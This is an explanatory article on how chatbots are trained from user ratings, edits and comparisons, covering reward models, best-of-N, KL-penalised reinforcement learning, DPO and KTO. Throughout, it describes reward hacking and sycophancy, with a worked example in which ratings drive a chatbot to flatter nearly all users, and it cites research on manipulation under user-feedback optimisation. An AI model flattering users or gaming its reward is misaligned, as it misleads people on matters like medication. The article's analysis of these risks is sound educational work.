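# Training chatbots on user ratings and suggested replies, and the risks of optimising for engagement

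## What feedback do users give a chatbot, and what is a reward function?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Companies train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by using people's judgements of its replies. At first, these judgements came mainly from people the developers paid. Once the public began to use chatbots, developers could also learn from users, who rate replies, correct them, argue with them or leave the conversation. User feedback is any rating, correction, message or behaviour from an ordinary user that someone uses to judge a chatbot's reply.

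### What one disliked answer leaves behind

Suppose a man takes tablets for high blood pressure, feels well, and asks a chatbot whether he can stop. The chatbot tells him to talk to his doctor first, because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. The advice is good, but he doesn't like it.

A user can press the thumbs-down button, but from that the developer learns only that the user disliked the reply, not why. In ChatGPT, the user can then open a menu labelled "Select an issue", which includes an option for a safety or legal concern, according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content. If one of the options fits the complaint, the user can select it to give the developer a more specific reason.

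Some products also let the user write the answer he wanted. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes in *Sending Feedback* a field named "desired_response" for a reply that someone has edited. A suggested reply (research papers also call it a gold correction) contains far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It can also be wrong, as this user might well write, "Yes, you can stop if you feel fine."

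A user can also ask for a new answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents that, by May 2023, ChatGPT followed a regenerated reply with a question about whether it was better than the first, worse or the same. The user's choice gives the developer a comparison between two replies to the same prompt.

A user who presses no button may still complain in his next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort feedback in messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points out a mistake and says how to fix it, or asks for missing information. They labelled the user messages in 109 real conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback, very little of it praise. A complaint can show which words in a reply should not have been there. In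 an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for YES or NO, receives a full sentence, and objects that he had asked for YES or NO only.

Finding these messages automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find them, it caught only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and about four in ten of those it flagged were not feedback. Praise also doesn't always mean that the chatbot did well. When they read the conversations, they found users praising it for going along with requests it should have refused.

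Finally, he can close the window. This is the most ambiguous feedback, since people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up, and some thank the chatbot as they leave. When the task ends in an action, *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests looking at what the user did. A user who politely gives up on a shopping assistant buys nothing, and a returned item or cancelled booking can reveal a fault the user could not see at the time. For the man with the tablets, the consequence may come years later, and no developer will connect it with the conversation.

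Regenerating a reply, rephrasing a question and leaving are implicit feedback, meaning that developers infer satisfaction from users' behaviour or later messages. Among the explicit kinds, people prefer the quick ones. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had judged a regenerated reply and 29% had written a comment. They recruited some participants on AI forums and screened others for having given feedback, so these percentages are much too high for users in general, though the ranking is probably more reliable.

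### Where the reward enters training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

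The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own replies to a set of prompts, each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this order for ChatGPT.

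The reward function is the rule that produces the score. For some tasks it can be very simple, such as one point for a correct answer to a sum and zero for a wrong one. Lambert treats training on such checkable answers as a separate stage from training on human preferences, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

Nobody can write a rule like that for advice about blood pressure tablets, or ask a person to rate every reply the model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score that people would give. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they usually train it on 100,000 to 500,000 pairs of replies, with the better reply in each pair marked. A good reward model then picks the better reply in 68 to 75% of pairs it has not seen before, so it disagrees with people on at least a quarter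 of them. Developers train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, even though some of those scores are wrong.

Researchers call the chatbot model the policy because it can be seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Users interact only with the policy, which writes the replies that the reward model scores.

Developers can use suggested replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and thumbs and comparisons to train a reward model. Feedback can also change a chatbot without being used in training, if it affects which version is released. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product, and compares thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

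### Users and paid annotators

Users give feedback for free, though the developer still has to sort it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the price of a human comparison at 2 to 5 dollars and recommends three annotators for each pair, so even the smallest dataset in its recipe costs 200,000 dollars or more. Using a language model as the judge costs about a tenth as much.

Annotators follow instructions. Those who compared replies for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) focused on helpfulness and safety. Users rate replies without instructions, so a thumbs-down may mean that the reply was false, too long, rude or merely unwelcome. Even with instructions, annotators can still be biased. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it partly attributed the chatbot's wordiness to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

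Users have more context than annotators. A user knows what he meant by his question, and if he asked for code, he can run it, while an annotator usually has only the text. But this advantage doesn't help when the user can't check the answer, so *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can verify the result. The man with the tablets can't verify the answer he was given just by feeling well. An annotator with a medical reference would be a better judge of it, even without knowing his case.

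The last difference is how much information the model has about the person judging its replies. It normally has none about an annotator, but a user may have talked to the same chatbot for months, and the chatbot may draw on those conversations. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes personalising replies with past chats and data from connected apps. Such information can improve a reply, for example by letting it take account of the user's other medicines, but it can also be used to fit the reply to what the user would like to hear. The harmful form of this is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or validating them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

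### Four aims in one number

A developer may want correct answers, safe answers, satisfied users and frequent use. OpenAI says it considers the first three, among other things, when it chooses reward signals. For the fourth, it says it examines usage patterns in A/B tests.

The advice to see a doctor before stopping the tablets is correct and safe, but it annoys the user. A cheerful "yes" would please him, but it would be wrong and unsafe. A chatbot can also be safe without giving correct answers. If it declines every medical question, it gives no dangerous advice, but the user learns nothing.

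Developers can also measure engagement, meaning how much people use a chatbot. Two common measures are the length of conversations and retention, the share of users who are still active or come back after a given number of days. Length is the cruder measure, because a complete answer may end a conversation, while an incomplete one can prolong it by making the user ask again. Retention is a better measure, since people return to chatbots that help them, but they also return to ones that merely please them, and retention alone does not distinguish between the two.

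Reinforcement learning needs one score per reply, so a developer with several aims has to weight them and add them up. The chosen weights affect how the chatbot behaves. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises in ways that do not serve what it was meant to measure. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, hoping to capture helpfulness, but users tend to reward reassurance. A chatbot that becomes more reassuring then gets a higher reward while giving worse medical advice. If the developer had only wanted satisfied users, this would not be reward hacking, because the reward would have worked as intended and the fault would lie in the aim.

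### From a chatbot that asked to the feedback button

Developers had the idea of learning from users well before ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" that made small talk by choosing replies from a fixed stock. After each message from its partner, it estimated how satisfied the partner was. If the estimate was above a threshold, the partner's message became a training example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If it was below, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The partner's answer became a training example for a second task, predicting the feedback a conversation would draw.

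The chatbot was tested on picking the right reply out of 20. Trained on 20,000 examples of conversation between humans, it was right 30.3% of the time, and adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 39.7%. With the full 131,000 human examples, the gain was only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as adding 60,000 ordinary messages from satisfied partners, although the chatbot could have used only about half of the answers word for word. Many of the rest were instructions, such as telling the chatbot to answer the question about having children.

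Hancock and colleagues also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, keeping only those that its partners seemed to like. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%, so a partner's satisfaction did not make a reply worth copying. The partners in all these experiments were crowdworkers paid to chat, and people with a real question may behave differently.

Three years later, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, collected nearly every kind of explicit feedback in one interface, again from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers talked to a chatbot that could search the internet and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they wrote what was wrong and chose a cause from a menu. Depending on the cause, they then supplied a better search query, the relevant search result or a better reply. The researchers used the better replies for supervised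 fine-tuning, the satisfactory-or-not labels to train a reward model, and the other corrections to train the parts of the system that handled searching. Meta used material from this project in BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it built that year.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a way to get users' feedback, and ran a contest for reports of problems with prizes of up to 500 dollars in credits. As the audience grew, the feedback forms became narrower. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a free-text form, then thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a comment box, and by May 2024 a menu of reasons and a choice between two responses shown side by side. They think this design favours quick individual judgements of performance and leaves little room for social or ethical objections.

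### What companies collect now

When users rate a reply from one of the leading assistants, they can give the company much more than the rating. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the entire conversation attached to a piece of feedback may go into training, even if the user has opted out of training. If a user has switched off the setting that saves Gemini activity and then submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats with Gemini, including uploaded files, lets trained reviewers read them and may keep them for up to three years. For consumer products, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it, possibly for training. The business version of the same page rules out training on customers' conversations by default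 but makes an exception for those that someone rates. A user who gives a thumbs-down to advice about their medication may therefore be handing over everything they have said about their health in that conversation.

Other developers say less. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* mentions that the models behind its Copilot assistant can learn from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* (2025) lists "Feedback Data" among the material used to train the company's models. At Google, suggested replies now come mostly from paid reviewers, who read a sample of Gemini chats and propose better responses, which Google uses to improve its models.

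Most of this describes what companies may do with feedback, and fewer cases of actual training are confirmed. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with labelled comparisons. OpenAI also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Implicit feedback has been used too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router, the component that decided whether a fast or a slower model would answer, which OpenAI trained continuously on signals that included users switching models. This training taught the system which model to use rather than teaching a model what to say.

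Users who never rate anything also contribute. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, examined the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, though the policies often lacked essential detail. Google also records how often a person uses Gemini and keeps that record until the person deletes their account. None of the companies discloses in these documents how much weight its reward function gives to a thumbs-up, a long conversation or a return visit.

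## How is a thumbs-up turned into a change in the model?

To train a chatbot on user ratings, developers start with a log of conversations in which users have given only a few replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They usually train a reward model on this log and use its scores to change the chatbot's replies, but they can also train the chatbot directly on the ratings.

Suppose people ask a chatbot to comment on their job application letters, and it answers in two styles. A plain reply lists what to fix, and a flattering reply lists the same things after calling the letter outstanding. Plain replies get 60 thumbs-up per 100 ratings, and flattering ones get 75. Before training, 20% of the replies are flattering. These numbers are invented to show how each method turns ratings into a change in the chatbot, and how large that change is.

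### A score from single ratings

The simplest reward model is a classifier that predicts whether a reply will get a thumbs-up. Write x for the conversation up to and including the user's request, and y for the reply. The classifier reads both and produces a number s(x, y), which can be positive or negative. The logistic function σ turns that number into a probability p:

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

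Here exp(−s) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −s. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, and higher scores give higher chances.

Training compares the prediction with what the user did. Let t be 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if the user gave a thumbs-down. The cross-entropy loss for that rating is

loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

where log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for any rating, because the other is multiplied by zero. Confident mistakes are expensive. If the reply gets a thumbs-down, a prediction of 70% costs 1.2 and a prediction of 99% costs 4.6. Training adjusts the classifier to make the average loss over the whole log as small as possible.

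Average loss is lowest when the classifier predicts the true rate. For plain replies, that rate is 60%, and predicting it gives an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 50% and 0.984 for 90%. A classifier that can tell the two styles apart will therefore learn to predict 60% for plain replies and 75% for the other style.

The developer can use either p or s as the reward. The score s is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a thumbs-up divided by the chance of a thumbs-down. Plain replies have odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and flattering replies have odds of 75 to 25, or 3. Their scores therefore differ by log 3 − log 1.5 = log 2, or about 0.69. With p as the reward, the gap is only 0.15, so the same ratings would push the chatbot much less. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used log odds as the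 reward when a classifier trained on Amazon reviews stood in for human judges.

Meta used a cross-entropy classifier of this kind for its assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it on heart reactions and counted a reply without a heart as a 0. The same formula works for any yes-or-no signal, including one that shows only that the user stayed, not that the user was pleased. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) at the chatbot company Chai trained a classifier on signals such as whether the user sent another message.

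### A score from pairs

When someone has compared two replies to the same request, developers usually train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of replies A and B, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

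When reply A beats reply B in a comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. Training therefore raises A's score relative to B's when the reward model scores A below B or too little above it.

A gap of log 2 means that the flattering reply wins with probability 2/(2 + 1), or two comparisons in three. If different users rate one flattering and one plain reply, only the flattering reply gets a thumbs-up in 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of cases, and only the plain reply does in 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%. Leaving out the cases in which both get the same rating, the flattering reply again wins two times in three. People who see the replies side by side might still choose differently, perhaps because the flattery becomes obvious next to a plain reply.

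OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the labelers' own example replies averaged 0.

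*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the formula's assumptions about people: every reply has one true score, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. The formula therefore treats real disagreement between users as noise. If a third of users dislike flattery and the rest enjoy it, the reward model learns a moderate preference for flattery, which may not match any user's preference.

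Sun and colleagues describe a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots using 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a reply in a training set usually appears in only one. That is too little data to score each reply separately, but a reward model takes the text as input and can apply what it learned from one reply to similar ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put replies in the right order, which an ordinary classifier can do as well as a Bradley-Terry model. The right order is enough for picking the best of several replies, but the penalised training described below also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

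### Why thumbs rarely come in pairs

A user normally sees one reply to a question and may rate it, but the rating doesn't compare that reply with another reply to the same question. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that this makes the standard method for paired comparisons "not directly applicable" to thumbs, so they used a method for single labels to train chatbots on simulated users. Pairs are available when a user regenerates a reply, chooses between replies shown side by side, or edits a reply, in which case the edited version is paired with the original.

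A developer could pair a thumbs-up from one conversation with a thumbs-down from another, but no user compared those two responses. The ratings may differ because the questions differ. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so its thumbs-up come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-down mostly from coding requests.

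A classifier trained on single ratings faces the same problem. It can safely lower its score for every answer to a coding question by the same amount, since those answers compete only with one another. But if it learns to penalise code itself, it will wrongly mark down a writing reply that happens to include some. Jung and colleagues correct for the different mix of questions in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They give a thumbs-down more weight if it's on the kind of question that usually earns a thumbs-up, and less if it's on the kind that usually doesn't. A small extra model estimates which kind a question is. The correction assumes that the questions are the only important difference between the two groups, so it can't remove a difference between the people who gave the ratings.

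### Choosing the best of N replies

A developer can use a reward model to improve the chatbot's answers without changing the chatbot. For each request, the chatbot writes N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues did this at Chai, and usually described it as rejecting low-scoring samples.

In the example, the user gets a flattering reply whenever at least one of the N replies is flattering. The chance of this is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four replies, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. The size of the reward gap doesn't affect this chance. If flattering replies got 61 thumbs-up per 100 instead of 75, an accurate reward model would still rank them first every time, so the chance with four replies would still be 59%. A real reward model scores individual replies and makes mistakes, so other differences in the scores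 would often outweigh a gap that small.

The method is easy to stop using because the original chatbot is unchanged, but every answer takes N times as much computation to write. Developers can avoid the extra computation by training the chatbot to reproduce the winning replies. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta did this for Llama 2. In 2025, Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on the best of four replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

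### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the chatbot. The usual algorithm in the early papers is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the chatbot can change in one step.

If training only maximises the reward, the best strategy is to find the highest-scoring reply and give it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If the reward is imperfect, the model can also drift into strange text that the reward model has never seen and scores too highly.

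Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting version. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives reply y, and π₀(y) the probability that the starting model gives it. The starting model is normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The training objective is

average over replies y from π of [r(y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

where r(y) is the reward. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are:

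KL(π, π₀) = sum over all replies of π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The positive number β sets how strongly training penalises this difference.

Ziegler and colleagues brought this objective to the training of language models on human preferences, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, still presents it as the standard objective and explains how developers apply it. The chatbot writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training applies the KL penalty at each token and usually adds the reward model's score only at the end of the reply.

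### Where the penalised training ends up

The objective has an exact solution. Writing out the penalty gives

sum of π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The reward can go inside the logarithm, because r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β). The expression becomes

−β × sum of π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a set of probabilities, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all replies, and define

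q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting q turns the whole objective into

−β KL(π, q) + β log Z

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never above zero and reaches zero only when π and q are identical, so the best possible model is q. It gives each reply its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive this result in this way in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

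The recipe is easiest to apply to the ratio of flattering to plain replies, which starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies this ratio by exp(log 2 / β), which equals 2 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, the factor is 4 and the ratio becomes 1, so half of all replies are flattering. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1,024 and the ratio becomes 256, so 99.6% are flattering.

| β | Factor on the ratio | Flattering replies | Thumbs-up per 100 ratings |
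|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20% | 63 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 65 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 67.5 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 89% | 73 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.6% | 75 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would see satisfaction rise from 63 to 75 and miss that the chatbot had gone from flattering one user in five to flattering nearly everyone.

With β = 0.5, the penalty stops the increase at 50%. Moving from 20% to 50% raises the average reward by 0.21 and adds a penalty of 0.11. Moving from 20% to 99.6% would raise the reward by 0.55 but add a penalty of 0.79. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that same increase is only 0.16.

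Flattery can become common even if it starts out rare. If only 1% of replies had been flattering at first, training with β = 0.1 would still raise that share to 91%. A reply with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models give almost every text some small probability. The penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so a strong penalty holds back the correction of factual errors as well as flattery.

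The example assumes that every reply belongs to one of two styles and that all replies in a style have the same reward. It also assumes that the ratings are a fair sample, with the same kinds of letters and users behind both styles, that the reward model has learned those ratings exactly, and that its log odds are the only reward. Training is assumed to reach the optimum, which real training may never do, and people are assumed to keep rating flattery as they did when it was less common. If users grew tired of flattery, the old reward model would keep rewarding it until someone retrained it on new ratings.

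Published values of β are hard to compare with the example because reward models use different scales. The result depends only on the reward divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports PPO runs with β = 0.05, and 0.0325 for larger reward models, on the view that better reward models are harder to exploit, so training needs less restraint.

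The KL measure also lets us compare this training with best-of-N, which has no β. Beirami and colleagues proved that choosing the best of N replies moves the chatbot's behaviour by at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had taken to be the exact figure. For N = 4 the limit is 0.64, but the actual movement in the example is 0.36, compared with 0.22 for reinforcement learning at β = 0.5. However large N is, the movement in the example can't exceed 1.61, which is its value when every reply is flattering.

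### DPO: training directly on pairs

Reinforcement learning is laborious. Jung and colleagues count four models that have to be in memory at once: the chatbot in training, its starting version, the reward model, and a further model that estimates how much reward to expect. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the last two. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, runs the solution above backwards. If the best model is q, then its probabilities reveal the reward that produced it:

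r(y) = β log[q(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is difficult to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of q gives a loss for a pair in which A beat B:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

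This is the same loss used for the reward model, except that the rewards now come from the chatbot's own probabilities. Training makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model, and makes larger changes for pairs that the chatbot still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weighting, the model answered requests for summaries with strings of repeated words.

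DPO should produce the same result for the letter-writing chatbot. Suppose β is 0.5 and people prefer the flattering reply in two comparisons out of three. When flattering replies reach 50%, their probability has risen by a factor of 2.5 and that of plain replies has fallen to 0.625 of its starting value. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × log(2.5/0.625) = 0.5 × log 4 = log 2. This corresponds to the two-in-three preference in the comparisons, so further training would not change the probabilities.

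Here β can be compared across experiments because the preference comparisons fix the scale of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. In the example, which uses the same two values, the optimal chatbot flatters nearly all of its users at 0.1 and half of them at 0.5.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DPO did at least as well as PPO. It has since become popular, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with being simpler and more stable. However, Z cancels only when both replies answer the same prompt, so DPO can't directly use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from separate conversations.

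### KTO: training directly on single labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), does not require pairs of replies. It needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

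It begins with how much more likely a reply has become since training started:

u(y) = log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

It compares this with a reference point z₀, which is the KL divergence between the current and starting models, or roughly the average value of u over the replies the model now gives. The value of a reply labelled good is

v(y) = λ₊ σ(β(u(y) − z₀))

and the value of a reply labelled bad is

v(y) = λ₋ σ(β(z₀ − u(y)))

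The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much good and bad labels count, and β now controls how quickly the value levels off. The loss is the weight minus the value. Training lowers the loss by raising good replies above the reference point and pushing bad ones below it.

The reference point, z₀, gives the model something to compare a reply with, as the second reply does in a pair. If the model makes a good reply more likely by changing its behaviour in general, z₀ rises too and little is gained. Calculating z₀ properly would require many new replies, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the examples at hand. They match each prompt with a reply to a different prompt, average the values of u, and replace a negative average with zero. Leaving out the reference point lowered one model's score on a test of school mathematics by 4 points.

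The weights matter when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good labels between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. In the example, the starting mix gets 63 thumbs-up and 37 thumbs-down per 100 ratings, so with λ₊ = 1, λ₋ should be between about 1.1 and 1.7. If λ₋ is 1.5, then at the first step of training the 40 thumbs-down on every 100 plain replies exactly cancel the 60 thumbs-up, while flattering replies keep a surplus of 75 − 37.5 = 37.5. Training therefore raises the share of flattering replies, and the share of plain ones falls because the two must add up to 100%. KTO isn't designed to reproduce the odds of 1.5 and 3, so the final share isn't a simple figure like the 50% above, and it depends on the weights as well as on β.

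The further a reply is from the reference point, the less KTO changes the model in response to its label. This helps when a user pressed the wrong button, because a label that contradicts the other ratings then has little effect. A correct label that is difficult to learn may also have little effect.

KTO's results are good but less settled than DPO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test they gave KTO a single labelled reply per prompt, 72% less data than DPO had. Its answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. But Jung and colleagues found that KTO produced only about half of DPO's improvement on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. Their alternative trains the chatbot as a thumbs classifier, with β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the score s. They proved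 that the classifier's cross-entropy loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same replies, so reducing it also lowers the upper limit on the DPO loss. In most of these experiments, the good and bad labels came from existing comparisons or scores, which are less messy than real thumbs ratings.

Researchers still use KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it in order. *SLIME* (2026) proposes a new method for pairs and presents KTO as one of the established methods. In the production system that Han and colleagues describe, Meta kept separate reward models so it could combine hearts with other aims.

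### Adding several rewards together

If a developer trains a separate reward model for each aim, the weighted sum of their scores is

R(y) = w₁ r₁(y) + w₂ r₂(y) + w₃ r₃(y)

Each r is one reward, such as one for helpfulness, safety or user ratings, and each w is its weight. R replaces r in the optimum of the penalised objective, so the pressure from each reward is its weight divided by β. The weights mean little unless the rewards have similar scales. A reward that varies between −10 and 10 can dominate one that varies between 0 and 1, even with a tenth of the weight. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes such comparisons easier.

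Suppose paid annotators prefer the plain replies in two comparisons out of three, the reverse of the users. A reward trained on their judgements alone, with β = 0.5, would reduce flattering replies from 20% to 6%. Now the developer adds the users' ratings, with weights of 0.7 for annotators and 0.3 for users. The annotators' reward is weaker because its weight has fallen from 1, and the users' reward cancels part of what remains. Flattering replies now fall from 20% to only 13%, more than twice the level that the same annotator judgements produced alone.

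Leaving the old weight at 1 and adding 0.3 on top would avoid the first loss but not the second. Flattering replies would then settle at about 9%.

Adding a second reward can dilute the first even when the two don't conflict. If a developer picks the most helpful of four replies, and helpfulness scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen reply will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations more helpful than a typical one. If the developer instead picks the reply with the highest total of helpfulness and a second, unrelated score with the same spread, the average gain in helpfulness falls to 0.73, because that reply is often not the most helpful of the four. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the weight on hearts and left the other weights alone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, which they attributed to "less optimization budget" for those aims.

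## What can a reply written by the user teach that a rating cannot?

A rating teaches a chatbot only about a reply it wrote itself. Suppose a user asks when the last bus leaves, and the chatbot gives the right time once in a thousand attempts. Even if it writes four replies and a perfect reward model picks the best, the user gets the right time in only 0.4% of cases, because the four replies rarely include it. A thumbs-down makes one wrong time less likely but leaves all the others possible. A user who writes "The last bus is at 23:40" supplies the answer in a single message.

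The developer can then use the user's reply as an example for the chatbot to copy, as the preferred reply in a comparison with the chatbot's own, or to measure how far off the chatbot's reply was.

### Three readings of an edit

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compare these readings for writing assistants, where a user receives a draft and edits it before using it. People edit because they need the email or summary, so nobody has to ask or pay them to do it. Here x is the request, y is the chatbot's draft and y′ is the user's version.

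Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on y′, the user's edited reply. Training raises the average of log π(y′), which makes the chatbot more likely to write that reply. This assumes that y′ is close to the best possible reply. If the user fixed only the worst sentence, the chatbot also learns to reproduce any flaws that remain.

Preference learning methods such as DPO can pair the draft with the user's edited version, y′, and treat y′ as the preferred reply. The only assumption is that the user improved the draft.

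The third reading measures how much the user changed the draft. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that changes one into the other, and it is zero if the user leaves the draft alone. A developer can train a model to predict this distance for any draft, then use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to make it small. This assumes that people edit bad drafts more than good ones, which is often false. If the draft is "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon", a user who changes Tuesday to Thursday corrects a serious error by changing one word, while a user who prefers "See you all on Tuesday at noon" changes three words and corrects nothing. The distance also leaves out what the user wrote, so it reduces a suggested reply to a kind of rating.

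Misra and colleagues work out what each reading can achieve under a simple model of users. They assume that if an ideal chatbot would give one reply, say, twice as often as another, users change the second into the first twice as often as the reverse. They also assume that, whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of writing the ideal reply. One round of edits therefore shrinks the distance between the chatbot's replies and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ of what it was. If γ is 0.3, up to 70% of the distance can remain. However many edits the developer collects, training the chatbot to imitate them may not remove the rest, because even a perfect imitator only reproduces the edited replies.

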